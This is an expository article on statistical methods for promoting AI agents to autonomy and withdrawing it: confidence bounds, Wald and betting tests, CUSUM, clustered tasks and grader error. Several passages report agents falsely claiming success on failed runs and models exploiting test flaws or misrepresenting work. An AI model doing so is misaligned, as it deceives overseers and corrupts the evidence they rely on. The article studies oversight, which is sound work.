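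Both choices are sensible. A lost game in a trial run uses up only computing time, so there is little reason to avoid an uncertain program. A company can use the same reasoning to decide which agent gets the next batch of reviewed tasks. Promotion is different because the company learns about an agent by reviewing its work, and may stop learning once nobody checks it. The usual reason to try an uncertain option is that there is no other way to learn about it, and here that is a reason for more review.

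### Failures too rare to test for

Everything above concerns failures common enough to turn up in a trial. To show that an agent causes a disaster less than once in a million tasks, a company would need to run about three million tasks without a disaster.

Safety engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when civil aircraft were relying more on software. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failing therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing, about 114,000 years. A Bayesian prior does not solve this, because someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test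 for only a thousand, must already believe in the million before the test starts.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but this took almost twelve times as much running time. The faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and each later repair removes a rarer one. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures gives much confidence that it has not.

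In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, the first failure would appear after more than a million years on average, and with 10,000 copies, after 114 years. Extrapolating from the faults already found did not help. For six test programs, they estimated with their model that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

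Faster testing helps only if the real system runs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warned that slower systems usually need more time per input, and that someone also has to judge whether each output is right. Judging outputs has since become a bigger problem. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing now allows very long simulated tests, which leaves doubts about whether the simulation and the automatic checking of results can be trusted. They stand by their basic message but reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system.

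Evidence on the safety of driverless cars did eventually accumulate. In 2016, *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show a rate that low with 95% confidence, which follows from the rule of three. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

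Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, takes about 8.8 billion miles. The RAND report calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need 400 years to drive that far. A post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, replied that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It said their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities. The company's detailed figures to March show 0.01 such crashes per million miles, against 0.23 for human drivers. That is about three crashes in 220.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 50, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

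The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries in that comparison. Three crashes in 220.6 million miles give an exact 95% upper bound of 3.5 per 100 million miles, so we can't conclude from the combined count that fatal crashes are rarer than the national rate of 1.09. Even 270 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of about 1.1. The comparison with the national rate is also rough because the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

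Most of this evidence also came too late to inform the decision to put driverless cars on public roads. The company could collect hundreds of millions of miles only by deploying the cars, so it had to justify the first miles in some other way.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Evidence from earlier agents can replace some of the tasks. A prior with beta parameters 39 and 1 is as strong as 39 straight successes, so the new agent needs 20 more before the company can be 95% sure that p exceeds 0.95. Evidence from mediocre agents reduces the number of tasks very little. If the earlier record is worth 38 successes and 2 failures, the new agent still needs 54 straight successes. In effect, the company credits the new agent with tasks that other agents did. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the earlier products in such forecasts may be too few to represent their kind, and that the new one may differ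 from them in important ways. They knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses a single belief about the agent instead of a complete prior, and fills in the rest as pessimistically as that belief allows. Suppose the company is 80% sure that p is at least 0.99 and has no firm view otherwise. The most pessimistic prior puts the 80% exactly at 0.99 and the other 20% at 0.95, the unfit value that is hardest to rule out. The probability that the agent is good enough after n straight successes is then

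0.8 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ)

This passes 95% at n = 38. If the company is only 50% sure at the start, reaching that level takes n = 72, which is more than the exact bound requires. The method therefore saves time only for a company that already has good reason to be confident. The 2011 article urges engineers to state their confidence in a claim as a probability, and says that good engineering practice is evidence that software has no faults, not that it meets a particular failure rate. Few people would expect an agent built on a language model to be free of faults, so a belief that its reliability is 0.99 is more realistic.

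Grading outcomes on a scale can give more information per task than pass/fail scoring. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are half right and the rest are perfect. Its average score is 0.95, the same as if it failed 5% of tasks outright, but the variance is 0.0225 instead of 0.0475, so the same precision takes fewer than half as many tasks. Stephenson and colleagues note that scores between 0 and 1 never have a higher variance than pass/fail scores with the same average, which makes binomial intervals conservative for them. Using fewer tasks is justified only if a half-right output does about half the harm of a failure. For a payment sent to the wrong account, partial credit for the correct amount would be misleading.

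Granting an agent authority in small, reversible steps lowers the threshold. If staff can undo 80% of its failures at no cost, the average failure costs $20 rather than $100. The threshold then falls from 0.95 to 0.75, so 11 straight successes are enough to clear it, rather than 59. In Weber and Taneja's design, an agent moves separately for each skill from working in a sandbox to producing drafts to acting autonomously. A company can also limit the size of each step. If it checks the results after 50 tasks, an agent with a 0.90 success rate will have cost an extra $250 on average, assuming $100 per failure. The checked results also add to the agent's record.

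Reviewers can also focus on the cases where their time matters most. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes a gateway that predicts whether a supervisor would approve each action. It allows the action if the predicted probability is high, blocks it if the probability is low, and otherwise asks the supervisor. The prediction draws on similar past actions, so a few approvals for writing files to one folder also raise the predicted probability of approval for writing them to another.

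Ou tested the gateway on a simulated supervisor, with 1,500 decisions in each of six runs. Over the stages that counted, the gateway asked an average of 508 questions, compared with 940 if the supervisor had reviewed everything. During the validation stage, it decided 68% of actions without asking and was right on 97.3% of them. The simulated supervisor's preferences came from the same kind of formula that the gateway uses to predict them, so real supervisors may be harder to predict. The gateway also learns which actions a supervisor approves, and those actions do not always turn out well.

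Asking about uncertain cases saved reviews, but with the same number of questions, predictions trained on those cases were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for predictions trained on randomly chosen cases. The gap is small and varied between runs, but random questions also did better in a version where the supervisor's preferences never changed. Ou attributes this to the gateway never asking again about actions it has become confident about, which leaves any mistake or change there undetected.

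Targeted review also biases the measured success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, and one task in five is hard. Its overall success rate is 95.2%, but a company that reviews only the hard tasks will see 80%. No interval method can correct for this, because all of them treat the reviewed tasks as a fair sample. The company needs a separate random sample of all the agent's tasks and should compute the lower bound from that sample alone.

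## Checking the record repeatedly and withdrawing authority

Every bound so far assumes that the company computes it once, after a number of tasks fixed in advance. But a team can see the record after every task. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes teams that watch a reliability dashboard and ship the agent when the number looks good enough. The 5% cap on false promotions applies to a single look, so it doesn't cover this practice.

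### What each extra look adds

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the team recomputes the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound after every task. The bound can first clear 0.90 after 25 straight successes. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 0.90 achieves that with probability 0.9²⁵, or 7.2%, so the error already exceeds 5% at the first task where the bound can clear. If the agent fails once along the way, the bound can still clear at task 42, and with two failures it can clear at task 58, so the error keeps growing as the team keeps checking.

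| Tasks so far | Most failures that pass | Chance that an agent at 0.90 has been promoted by now |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 42 | 1 | 10.5% |
| 58 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 72 | 3 | 14.0% |
| 86 | 4 | 15.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 16.2% |

The exact bound has the same problem, although its error starts lower. The error is 4.7% at task 29, the earliest point at which a perfect record can pass, and rises to 10.3% by task 76.

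If the team keeps checking, the chance that it promotes this agent rises slowly towards 100%. The gap between the average k/n and the true rate shrinks as the record grows, but the gap measured in standard deviations keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed cut-off, including 1.645.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a sensible rule for candidates that neither pass nor clearly fail. The existing version stays in place, and the log records the result as inconclusive rather than as a rejection. The team may collect more data only if it planned to beforehand or uses a method that stays valid under repeated checking.

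### A few planned looks

The simplest remedy is to plan a small number of looks and divide the 5% among them. With two looks at 2.5% each, the shortest perfect record that clears 0.90 is 36 tasks instead of 29. With four looks it is 42, and with ten it is 51.

An early look can shorten a trial while adding little error. Suppose the company plans a trial of 100 tasks. The exact rule allows at most four failures, so an agent with a true success rate of 0.90 passes 2.4% of the time. Allowing a fifth failure would raise that error to 5.8%. The company can use some of the remaining error allowance to check the record at task 36 and promote the agent if it has had no failures. This brings the total error to 4.1%. An agent with a true success rate of 0.98 has a 48% chance of early promotion, so its trial lasts 69 tasks on average instead of 100.

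A company could also divide the allowed error among infinitely many looks, one after each task, with later looks getting ever smaller shares. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that this is valid but inefficient. If the share of the nth look is proportional to 1/n², an agent with a perfect record needs 125 tasks before its lower bound exceeds 0.90. The method counts the chance of error at each look as if it came from a new experiment, even though the record at task 60 is almost the same as the record at task 59.

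### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed for quality control and published in 1945, was designed for checking after every item. The company chooses two success rates, the threshold, here 0.90, and a higher rate at which it would regret not promoting the agent, here 0.98. It also sets the probability of each error it will accept, here 5% for promoting an agent whose true rate is 0.90 and 10% for failing to promote one whose true rate is 0.98.

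After each task, the test compares how probable the outcome is at the two rates and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running score:

- a success adds ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.085
- a failure adds ln(0.02/0.10) = −1.61

The trial continues until the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, which means promotion, or falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, which means refusal.

An agent that never fails is promoted after 34 tasks, since 2.89/0.085 is just under 34. One failure cancels about 19 successes, so an agent with one failure needs 54 tasks in all. Two failures within the first 13 tasks end the trial.

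The expected length follows from the average gain per task. At 0.98 this is 0.98 × 0.085 − 0.02 × 1.61, or 0.0513 before rounding. The score ends near 2.89 in nine trials out of ten and near −2.25 in the tenth, so

expected length ≈ (0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25) / 0.0513 ≈ 46 tasks

This ignores how far the final score overshoots its boundary, so the true average is slightly higher. A fixed-length trial with the same error limits needs 76 tasks.

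Wald's boundaries are approximate, so they guarantee only that the chance of promoting an agent at 0.90 stays below 1/18, or 5.6%. Raising the promotion boundary to ln 20 = 3.00 guarantees 5% but requires two more straight successes. The 10% limit on missed promotions applies only to agents at 0.98 and above. An agent at 0.95 is well over the threshold, but its score barely moves on average, and it has roughly an even chance of promotion. A company that would regret losing such an agent can set a lower second rate and accept a longer trial.

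### Betting against the threshold

The second rate is hard to choose for a new agent, so recent methods avoid the choice by treating the test as a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1 and thinks the agent's success rate, p, is above 0.90. Before each task, the bettor stakes some share of the money on success, at odds that would break even on average if p were exactly 0.90, so a winning stake of 9 cents earns 1 cent. If p is lower, the bets lose money on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that p is above 0.90.

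Ville's inequality, from the 1930s, measures how strong this evidence is. At fair or unfavourable odds, someone who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. To see why, suppose that everyone who reaches $20 stops there. Fair or unfavourable bets can't raise the average above the original $1, but if more than 5% of bettors reached $20, their money alone would bring the average above $1. The 5% limit holds however often the company checks, so it can look at the bettor's money after each task and promote the agent as soon as the money reaches $20.

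Statisticians call the bettor's money an e-value, where *e* stands for expectation. The money's expected value must be at most 1 when the agent is no better than the threshold.

Wald's test is one of these bets. It stakes 80% of the money each time, which multiplies the money by 0.98/0.90 after a success and by 0.2 after a failure, exactly the ratios in Wald's score. This stake also makes the money grow fastest if p is really 0.98, by a rule from the engineer John Kelly's work on gambling and information. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) recounts that work alongside Ville's. The plan that promotes only after 29 clean tasks in effect stakes everything each time, which reaches $20 after 29 straight successes but loses all the money at the first failure.

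A small stake is safe but slow. With a stake of 8% of the money per task, reaching $20 takes 339 straight successes. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, false certifications stayed at or below 4.71% for every stake tested, but the mean time to certify an agent ranged from 14.6 to 403.9 runs.

To avoid depending on one guess, the bettor can divide the dollar among many guesses and add up the results. If the money is spread evenly over success rates from 0.90 to 1, its value after n straight successes is

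10(1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹) / ((n + 1) · 0.9ⁿ)

This passes $20 at n = 43. If the money is instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, its value is 1/((n + 1) · 0.9ⁿ), which passes $20 at n = 69. It takes longer because nine tenths of the money is bet on rates below 0.90, and most of that is lost when the agent is good.

| Rule for a threshold of 0.90 | Straight successes needed | Tasks needed with one failure | When the company may check |
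|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | 29 | 46 | once, at a planned length |
| Wald's test against 0.98 | 34 | 54 | after every task |
| Uniform bet, 0.90 to 1 | 43 | 66 | after every task |
| Uniform bet, 0 to 1 | 69 | 94 | after every task |

The widest bet, uniform from 0 to 1, can also give an interval for the unknown rate p. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) describes playing a separate game, each with its own $1, against every possible value of p. The values whose games have not yet reached $20 form an interval. With probability at least 95%, the intervals after every task all contain p, and statisticians call this series a confidence sequence. With the uniform bet, the lower end is 0.739 after 20 successes in 20 tasks and 0.927 after 100 in 100. The exact bound for one planned look is 0.861 and 0.970 for the same records.

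For promotion, the bet from 0.90 to 1 is the best default when the company will check continuously and has not settled on a second rate. If it has, Wald's test is faster. A company that reviews records monthly anyway loses little by using a few planned looks.

### Sequential tests on agents and robots

Much of the recent practical work comes from robotics, where each trial takes a person's time. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, note that teams usually run each control program only 10 to 60 times. Adding trials after an unclear result and repeating an ordinary test invalidates the test's error rate. After each pair of trials, their method, STEP, decides either which of two programs is better or that more trials are needed, up to a limit the team sets beforehand. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods,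 with the largest savings on close comparisons. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential comparisons in simulation usually ended well before the 1,000 trials of the fixed plan, and that scores with partial credit could end them even sooner.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applied Wald's sequential test to check whether a language-model agent had got worse after a change. The experiments covered five models and three scenarios, with 7,605 trials costing $227 in total. The sequential test used 78% fewer trials than a fixed plan, though the paper puts the usual saving at about 50%. A saving well above that typically means that the agents were far from the borderline, where any sequential test stops early, so a team whose agent is near its threshold can expect a smaller saving. Bhardwaj is an independent researcher and was testing his own software.

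*Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) uses Wald's test to certify a model's reliability and calculates how many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, the test is expected to use. Its guarantee applies to models at or below the lower rate or at or above the higher one, but not to those in between, such as the agent at 0.95 described above.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea within a single run. A second model scores each step the agent takes, and the method raises an alarm as soon as the scores look enough like those of failed runs. Checking after every step would normally cause more false alarms, so the method sets its cut-off using the highest alarm score from each of a set of successful runs. On one of six datasets, stopping flagged runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the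 tokens. This limits the damage from one bad run but doesn't estimate the agent's success rate.

Reviewers' verdicts are often the scarcest input. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) considers a developer deciding whether an update made a model better, worse or neither. A language model judges every answer cheaply, people check some of the answers one at a time, and a betting test determines when to stop. This method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two question-answering datasets.

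The usual advice is to send people the cases the judge is unsure about, but this worked badly when the judge was good, needing more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. It rarely checks cases where the judge is confident, so each of those checks has to represent many others. Every bet then has to stay small, because one confident mistake by the judge would otherwise wipe out most of the bettor's money.

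### What is left to count after promotion

Once a betting test has promoted an agent, later results don't reverse the promotion. Bhardwaj and colleagues fed 340 consecutive failures to a process that had already certified its agent, and the certificate stood. This is the correct behavior, because the test bounds the chance of ever issuing a wrong certificate, and later failures don't change whether the earlier evidence was strong enough. Those failures do matter when deciding whether the agent should keep its authority, but that decision requires a separate rule and fresh data.

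Data become scarce at this point because outcomes that nobody reviews can't enter the record. If the company reviews a random 5% of cases, 1,000 tasks yield 50 data points. Even if all 50 are successes, the exact lower bound is 0.942.

The agent's own reports can't substitute for checked outcomes. *CURA* (2026) examined 71 failed runs of an agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent finished 64 of them by claiming success, and it never declared failure.

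Automatic screening helps reviewers find failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a simple classifier flagged 10% of runs on a customer-service benchmark, including 72% of the runs in which the agent wrongly claimed success. The best language-model judge found 13% of them with the same amount of review. As with any targeted review, the success rate still has to be estimated from the random sample.

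*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes spending a fixed percentage of the savings from autonomy on sampling. Under the earlier cost assumptions, reviewing 5% of cases costs $0.25 per task, about 6% of the $4 that an agent with p = 0.99 saves by acting alone.

### Which bound should trigger withdrawal

Withdrawing authority whenever the lower bound drops back below the threshold can remove it from reliable agents, because the bound is low when there is little evidence as well as when the agent is bad, and checking only a sample of cases leaves little evidence. With a threshold of 0.95 and a sample of 50 recent cases, this rule would withdraw authority from every agent at once, because even 50 successes out of 50 give a lower bound of 0.942.

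The upper bound, which is the highest success rate still consistent with the record, separates the two. When it falls below the threshold, the company has evidence that the agent is no longer good enough. The company looks for evidence that the success rate is above 0.95 before promoting the agent, and for evidence that it is below 0.95 before withdrawing authority.

At 95% confidence, the exact upper bound on the agent's success rate, calculated from the last 50 reviewed cases, falls below 0.95 when six or more are failures. This rule can be slow to detect a decline, because 50 reviews take 1,000 tasks when 5% of tasks are reviewed, and an agent whose success rate has dropped to 0.90 has at least six failures in 50 only 38% of the time. At 80% confidence, five failures are enough, and the chance of detecting that drop rises to 57%.

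The lower confidence level is usually the better choice. Wrongly withdrawing authority from an agent with p = 0.99 costs $4 per task in unnecessary review, while leaving it with an agent with p = 0.90 costs $5 per task in failures. Because these costs are so close, the company has little reason to require 95% confidence that an agent has become unfit. If failures are hard to undo, the company should act on even weaker evidence, and a single severe failure may justify withdrawing authority regardless of the confidence bound.

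The record also has to be recent, because past successes delay the point at which a decline shows in the average. Suppose an agent has three failures in 300 reviewed cases, and its success rate then falls to 0.90. Its overall average takes another 240 reviewed cases to drop to 0.95, which is 4,800 tasks if 5% are sampled for review.

### The gap between the two rules

Using different bounds for granting and withdrawing authority leaves a range of success rates in which the agent keeps whatever status it has. This prevents it from gaining and losing authority by chance. Suppose a rule with a single threshold grants authority after each batch of 50 reviewed cases if at least 95% were successes, and removes it otherwise. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% would pass 54% of the time, so its status would change after about half of all batches. Staff would have to stop and restart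 review every few weeks even though the agent had not changed.

With the gap, the company withdraws authority after five failures in a batch of 50 and restores it only after 59 straight successes under full review. The same agent loses authority after about one batch in ten and regains it in about one trial in twenty. An agent that is 0.99 reliable has five failures in fewer than one batch in 5,000. AWS's trust score has a similar gap between its thresholds for entry and removal.

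Agents whose reliability settles inside the gap are expensive. An agent whose reliability has fallen to 0.93 costs $7 per task without review and $5 with it. A batch of its outcomes reaches five failures only 27% of the time, so at 5% sampling the agent keeps its authority for about 3,700 more tasks on average. Narrowing the gap would again cause authority to be granted and withdrawn repeatedly. A rule that uses the order of the outcomes as well as their number is a better remedy.

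### How long a fall stays hidden

Fixed batches are slow to reveal a drop in reliability because a cluster of failures may be split between two batches or diluted by successes from before the drop. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids both problems. It keeps a score like Wald's, except that failures raise it and successes lower it. The score never falls below zero, so a good agent can't build up a negative score that would offset later failures.

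For a fall from 0.99 to 0.90, each reviewed failure adds ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.30 and each success subtracts ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.095, so it takes about 24 successes to cancel one failure. If the company sets the alarm just above 2.30, a single failure never triggers it, but a second failure does if no more than 24 reviewed successes came between them. The company can apply this rule with a tally sheet.

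Starting from a score of zero, the average number of reviewed cases before an alarm is

(1/q) · (1 + 1/(1 − (1 − q)²⁵))

where q is the failure rate. At q = 0.10 this is 21 cases, and at q = 0.01 it is 550. Dividing by the sampling rate converts both into tasks.

| Share of cases reviewed | Average tasks from the fall to the first reviewed failure | Average tasks from the fall to withdrawal | Failures by then | Average tasks between false withdrawals at 0.99 |
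|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 104 | 10 | 2,750 |
| 10% | 100 | 208 | 21 | 5,500 |
| 5% | 200 | 415 | 42 | 11,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,077 | 208 | 55,000 |

At twenty tasks a day and 5% sampling, the fall goes undetected for about four working weeks, and reviewers see only about two of the 42 failures. The fall costs the company about $2,000 more than it would have under full review. At 20% sampling, this extra loss is about $400, but routine review costs four times as much and false withdrawals happen four times as often.

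The last column can't be made infinite, because any rule that can still detect a fall in reliability after years of good work will eventually react to a run of bad luck. A company therefore can't cap the lifetime chance of a false withdrawal at 5%, as it did for false promotion. It can only choose how far apart false withdrawals are. Raising the alarm level spaces them out but also delays justified withdrawals. The level used here is low enough that even an agent with a reliability of 0.97, which is above the threshold, loses its authority after about 96 reviewed cases.

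In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rule on stored shortcuts, which let an agent answer a familiar type of question in one step instead of reasoning through it again. A shortcut goes wrong without warning when the facts behind it change. Many agent systems decide whether to keep a shortcut by adding one point for each success and subtracting one for each failure. Zhou and colleagues show that this counter is suited to detecting a collapse, such as a fall from 95% right to 5% right. To detect a fall from 95% to 75%, the counter should subtract about seven points for each failure. If it subtracts only one and the score has no upper limit, a shortcut whose accuracy has fallen to 75% has at least an even chance of never being removed.

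In a replay of 156 shortcuts that had gone stale, with a random 10% of uses checked, counters modelled on two existing systems left 50% and 47% of the shortcuts in service at the end. CUSUM left 2%, and removed shortcuts after 67 uses on average, compared with about 4,000 for the counters. In one plotted case, a betting test approved a shortcut after 33 checked answers. A change later cut the shortcut's reliability from 1.00 to 0.37, and CUSUM removed it on the fourth checked answer after the change.

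Most of these falls were far steeper than one from 0.99 to 0.90, which makes them easier to detect. The experiments also used small models and answers that a program could check exactly. When Zhou and colleagues tested real Wikidata edits, which changed only about 3% of a shortcut's answers in a typical year, the counters served more stale answers but were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall. Their lax approvals let them use more shortcuts, and even a slightly outdated shortcut was more accurate than the model's own reasoning. A strict rule is therefore worthwhile only if a decline in reliability would do serious damage.

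Asking a language model to watch for changes is a poor substitute. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a model read summaries of how a computing service was running and reported after each day whether the service had changed. In 57% of 46 deployments that later failed, it reported a change before one had happened.

### Who decides, and how an agent returns

*Making Agents More Consistent* requires a person to authorise every increase in autonomy but lets the system reduce autonomy without approval. This makes sense because a mistaken withdrawal wastes some review time, and a person can reverse it after looking at the failures. Waiting for a meeting to approve a justified withdrawal adds to the failures in the table. The company should write down the trigger for withdrawal when it promotes the agent, since a team that depends on the agent will find reasons to excuse the second failure.

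An agent that has lost its authority must earn it again on new tasks, because the old record describes its performance before the decline. But allowing unlimited new trials would remove the cap on false promotions, just as resetting a count of straight successes does. Zhou and colleagues therefore give the jth trial an error limit of 6/(π²j²) times the total. These limits never add up to more than the total, however many trials there are. With a total of 5% and a threshold of 0.95, the first trial requires 69 straight successes instead of 59, the second 96 and the third 111. The company can restart the sequence only after replacing or repairing the agent, so that the next trial tests something new.

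## When outcomes are not comparable independent trials

The interval methods assume that an agent's outcomes are independent trials with one fixed chance of success, scored without error. Real agents rarely meet all of these conditions. A bound looks just as precise when the conditions fail, so the company has to check them separately.

### Tasks that share a cause of failure

Suppose an agent completes 50 tasks without a failure, five for each of ten customers. If the tasks are independent, the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound on its success rate is 0.949. But the five tasks for any one customer share account settings and file formats, so an agent that can do one of them can probably do the other four. Those four add less evidence than four tasks for new customers would.

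Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in each group, and ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. ρ is 0 when outcomes within a group are no more alike than outcomes from different groups, and 1 when tasks in a group always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would estimate p equally well. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 tasks have an effective sample size of about 17, and the Wilson bound falls to 0.860.

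| ρ | Effective number of tasks | Wilson bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.949 | 0.942 |
| 0.04 | 43 | 0.941 | 0.933 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.860 | 0.835 |
| 0.74 | 13 | 0.824 | 0.789 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.787 | 0.741 |

Grouping can also push the rate of false promotions above its cap. An agent with p = 0.95 completes 60 independent tasks without a failure 4.6% of the time. If the tasks come in twelve groups of five, and each group has a 50% chance of sharing a single outcome and is otherwise independent, then ρ = 0.5 and the agent gets a perfect record 17% of the time. Other patterns of shared failure with the same ρ can raise this to about 36%, which is also the chance of 20 straight successes. Using the effective sample size of 20 therefore gives a probability close to the worst case for a perfect record.

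Betting tests have the same weakness. They assume that if an agent's reliability is at the threshold, its chance of succeeding on the next task never exceeds the threshold, whatever has happened so far. This assumption fails when several tasks come from the same customer, because four successes for that customer make a fifth more likely.

Repeated runs of one task also form a group. *HealthCraft* ran each of its 195 tasks three times and computed a Wilson interval of 21.5–28.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 24.8% of the 585 runs. If the runs were independent, the model would have passed all three on about 1.5% of tasks. It passed all three on 13.8%, and at least one on 37.9%. These figures imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.57 between runs of the same task, so the 585 runs give about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the interval should be about 20–30%.

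That value is not unusual. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times per question on two benchmarks. They measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several documents. For a fixed budget, they recommend running more tasks rather than more repeats. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 65% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each when ρ = 0.5.

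The number of sources that tasks come from can matter as much as the number of tasks. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a model's score varied across repeated draws of 100 of these problems. The standard deviation was 9.2 percentage points when the problems came from ten templates, compared with 2.7 points when they came from 100. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the full set only 51% of the time.

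The correlation was about 0.74 for templates but only about 0.04 for the software repositories behind SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. Even a small correlation matters when groups are large. Forty coding tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

A company can't estimate ρ from a perfect record, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster. Failures that come mostly from one customer or one afternoon suggest clustering, but even this evidence is unreliable when the outcomes come from few sources. Resampling whole repositories, a standard way to allow for groups, gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one.

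Qiu had more success estimating ρ from other systems. Values from ten randomly chosen coding systems brought coverage back to 94–95% for the other 119. A company can do the same with the records of earlier agents, if those include failures. But ρ depends on the agent as well as the tasks, and for most of the coding systems it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals missed their stated coverage, and only a Bayesian model of the groups achieved it. The simulated data matched the Bayesian method's assumptions, as in their simpler simulation, so the method may work less well on real groups.

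Without earlier records, the company can treat each customer, rather than each task, as one trial that succeeds only if all five tasks do. The chance that all five succeed can't be higher than the average chance that one does, so any lower bound on the first also holds for the second. Ten customers without a failure give an exact lower bound of 0.741, whatever ρ is, as long as the customers are independent of each other. A better option is to take one task from each of 59 customers and use the ordinary bound.

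### Outcomes that the grader gets wrong

A grader, whether a person, a test program or a language model, sometimes passes bad work and rejects good work. Write s for the share of real successes that it passes and f for the share of real failures that it passes. The observed pass rate is then, on average,

observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, and the grader passes every success and 30% of failures, the observed pass rate is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 93%. More tasks would only give a more precise estimate of 93%.

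With the same grader, an agent with p = 0.95 has an observed rate of 0.965, so it passes the 59-task plan 12% of the time instead of 4.8%. To restore the cap, the company should require a lower bound above 0.965, which takes 85 straight passes. This adjustment is needed because the grader only scores the trial and does not replace the people who review live work. The earlier example with human reviewers did not need it because the same people would have missed the same failures in live work.

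A grader that rejects good work has the opposite effect. If it passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures, every agent with a true success rate above 75% looks worse than it is. Even a perfect agent scores only 90% on average, so hardly any good agents would clear a 95% threshold.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the formula for p, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

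p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

The company has to estimate s and f by having people grade some of the same outcomes, and this adds uncertainty. Suppose people identify 20 real failures and find that the grader passed six. The estimate of f is 30%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 15% to 52%. With an observed rate of 93% and s = 1, p could then be from about 85% to 92%, even if the grader has scored a million tasks. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty.

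The correction is least useful when the grader is poor. If s is 0.9 and f is 0.8, dividing by their difference multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also points out that using one set of grader error rates for several models assumes that those rates are the same for each model. That assumption is doubtful for agents that exploit flaws in tests. Luo and colleagues audited the coding tasks that each model had passed and confirmed such exploits or misrepresented work on 24% of them for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5 and 11% for the later Fable 5.1. The models ran in different set-ups, so the figures can't be used to rank them, but they show how much a grader's error rate can change between model versions.

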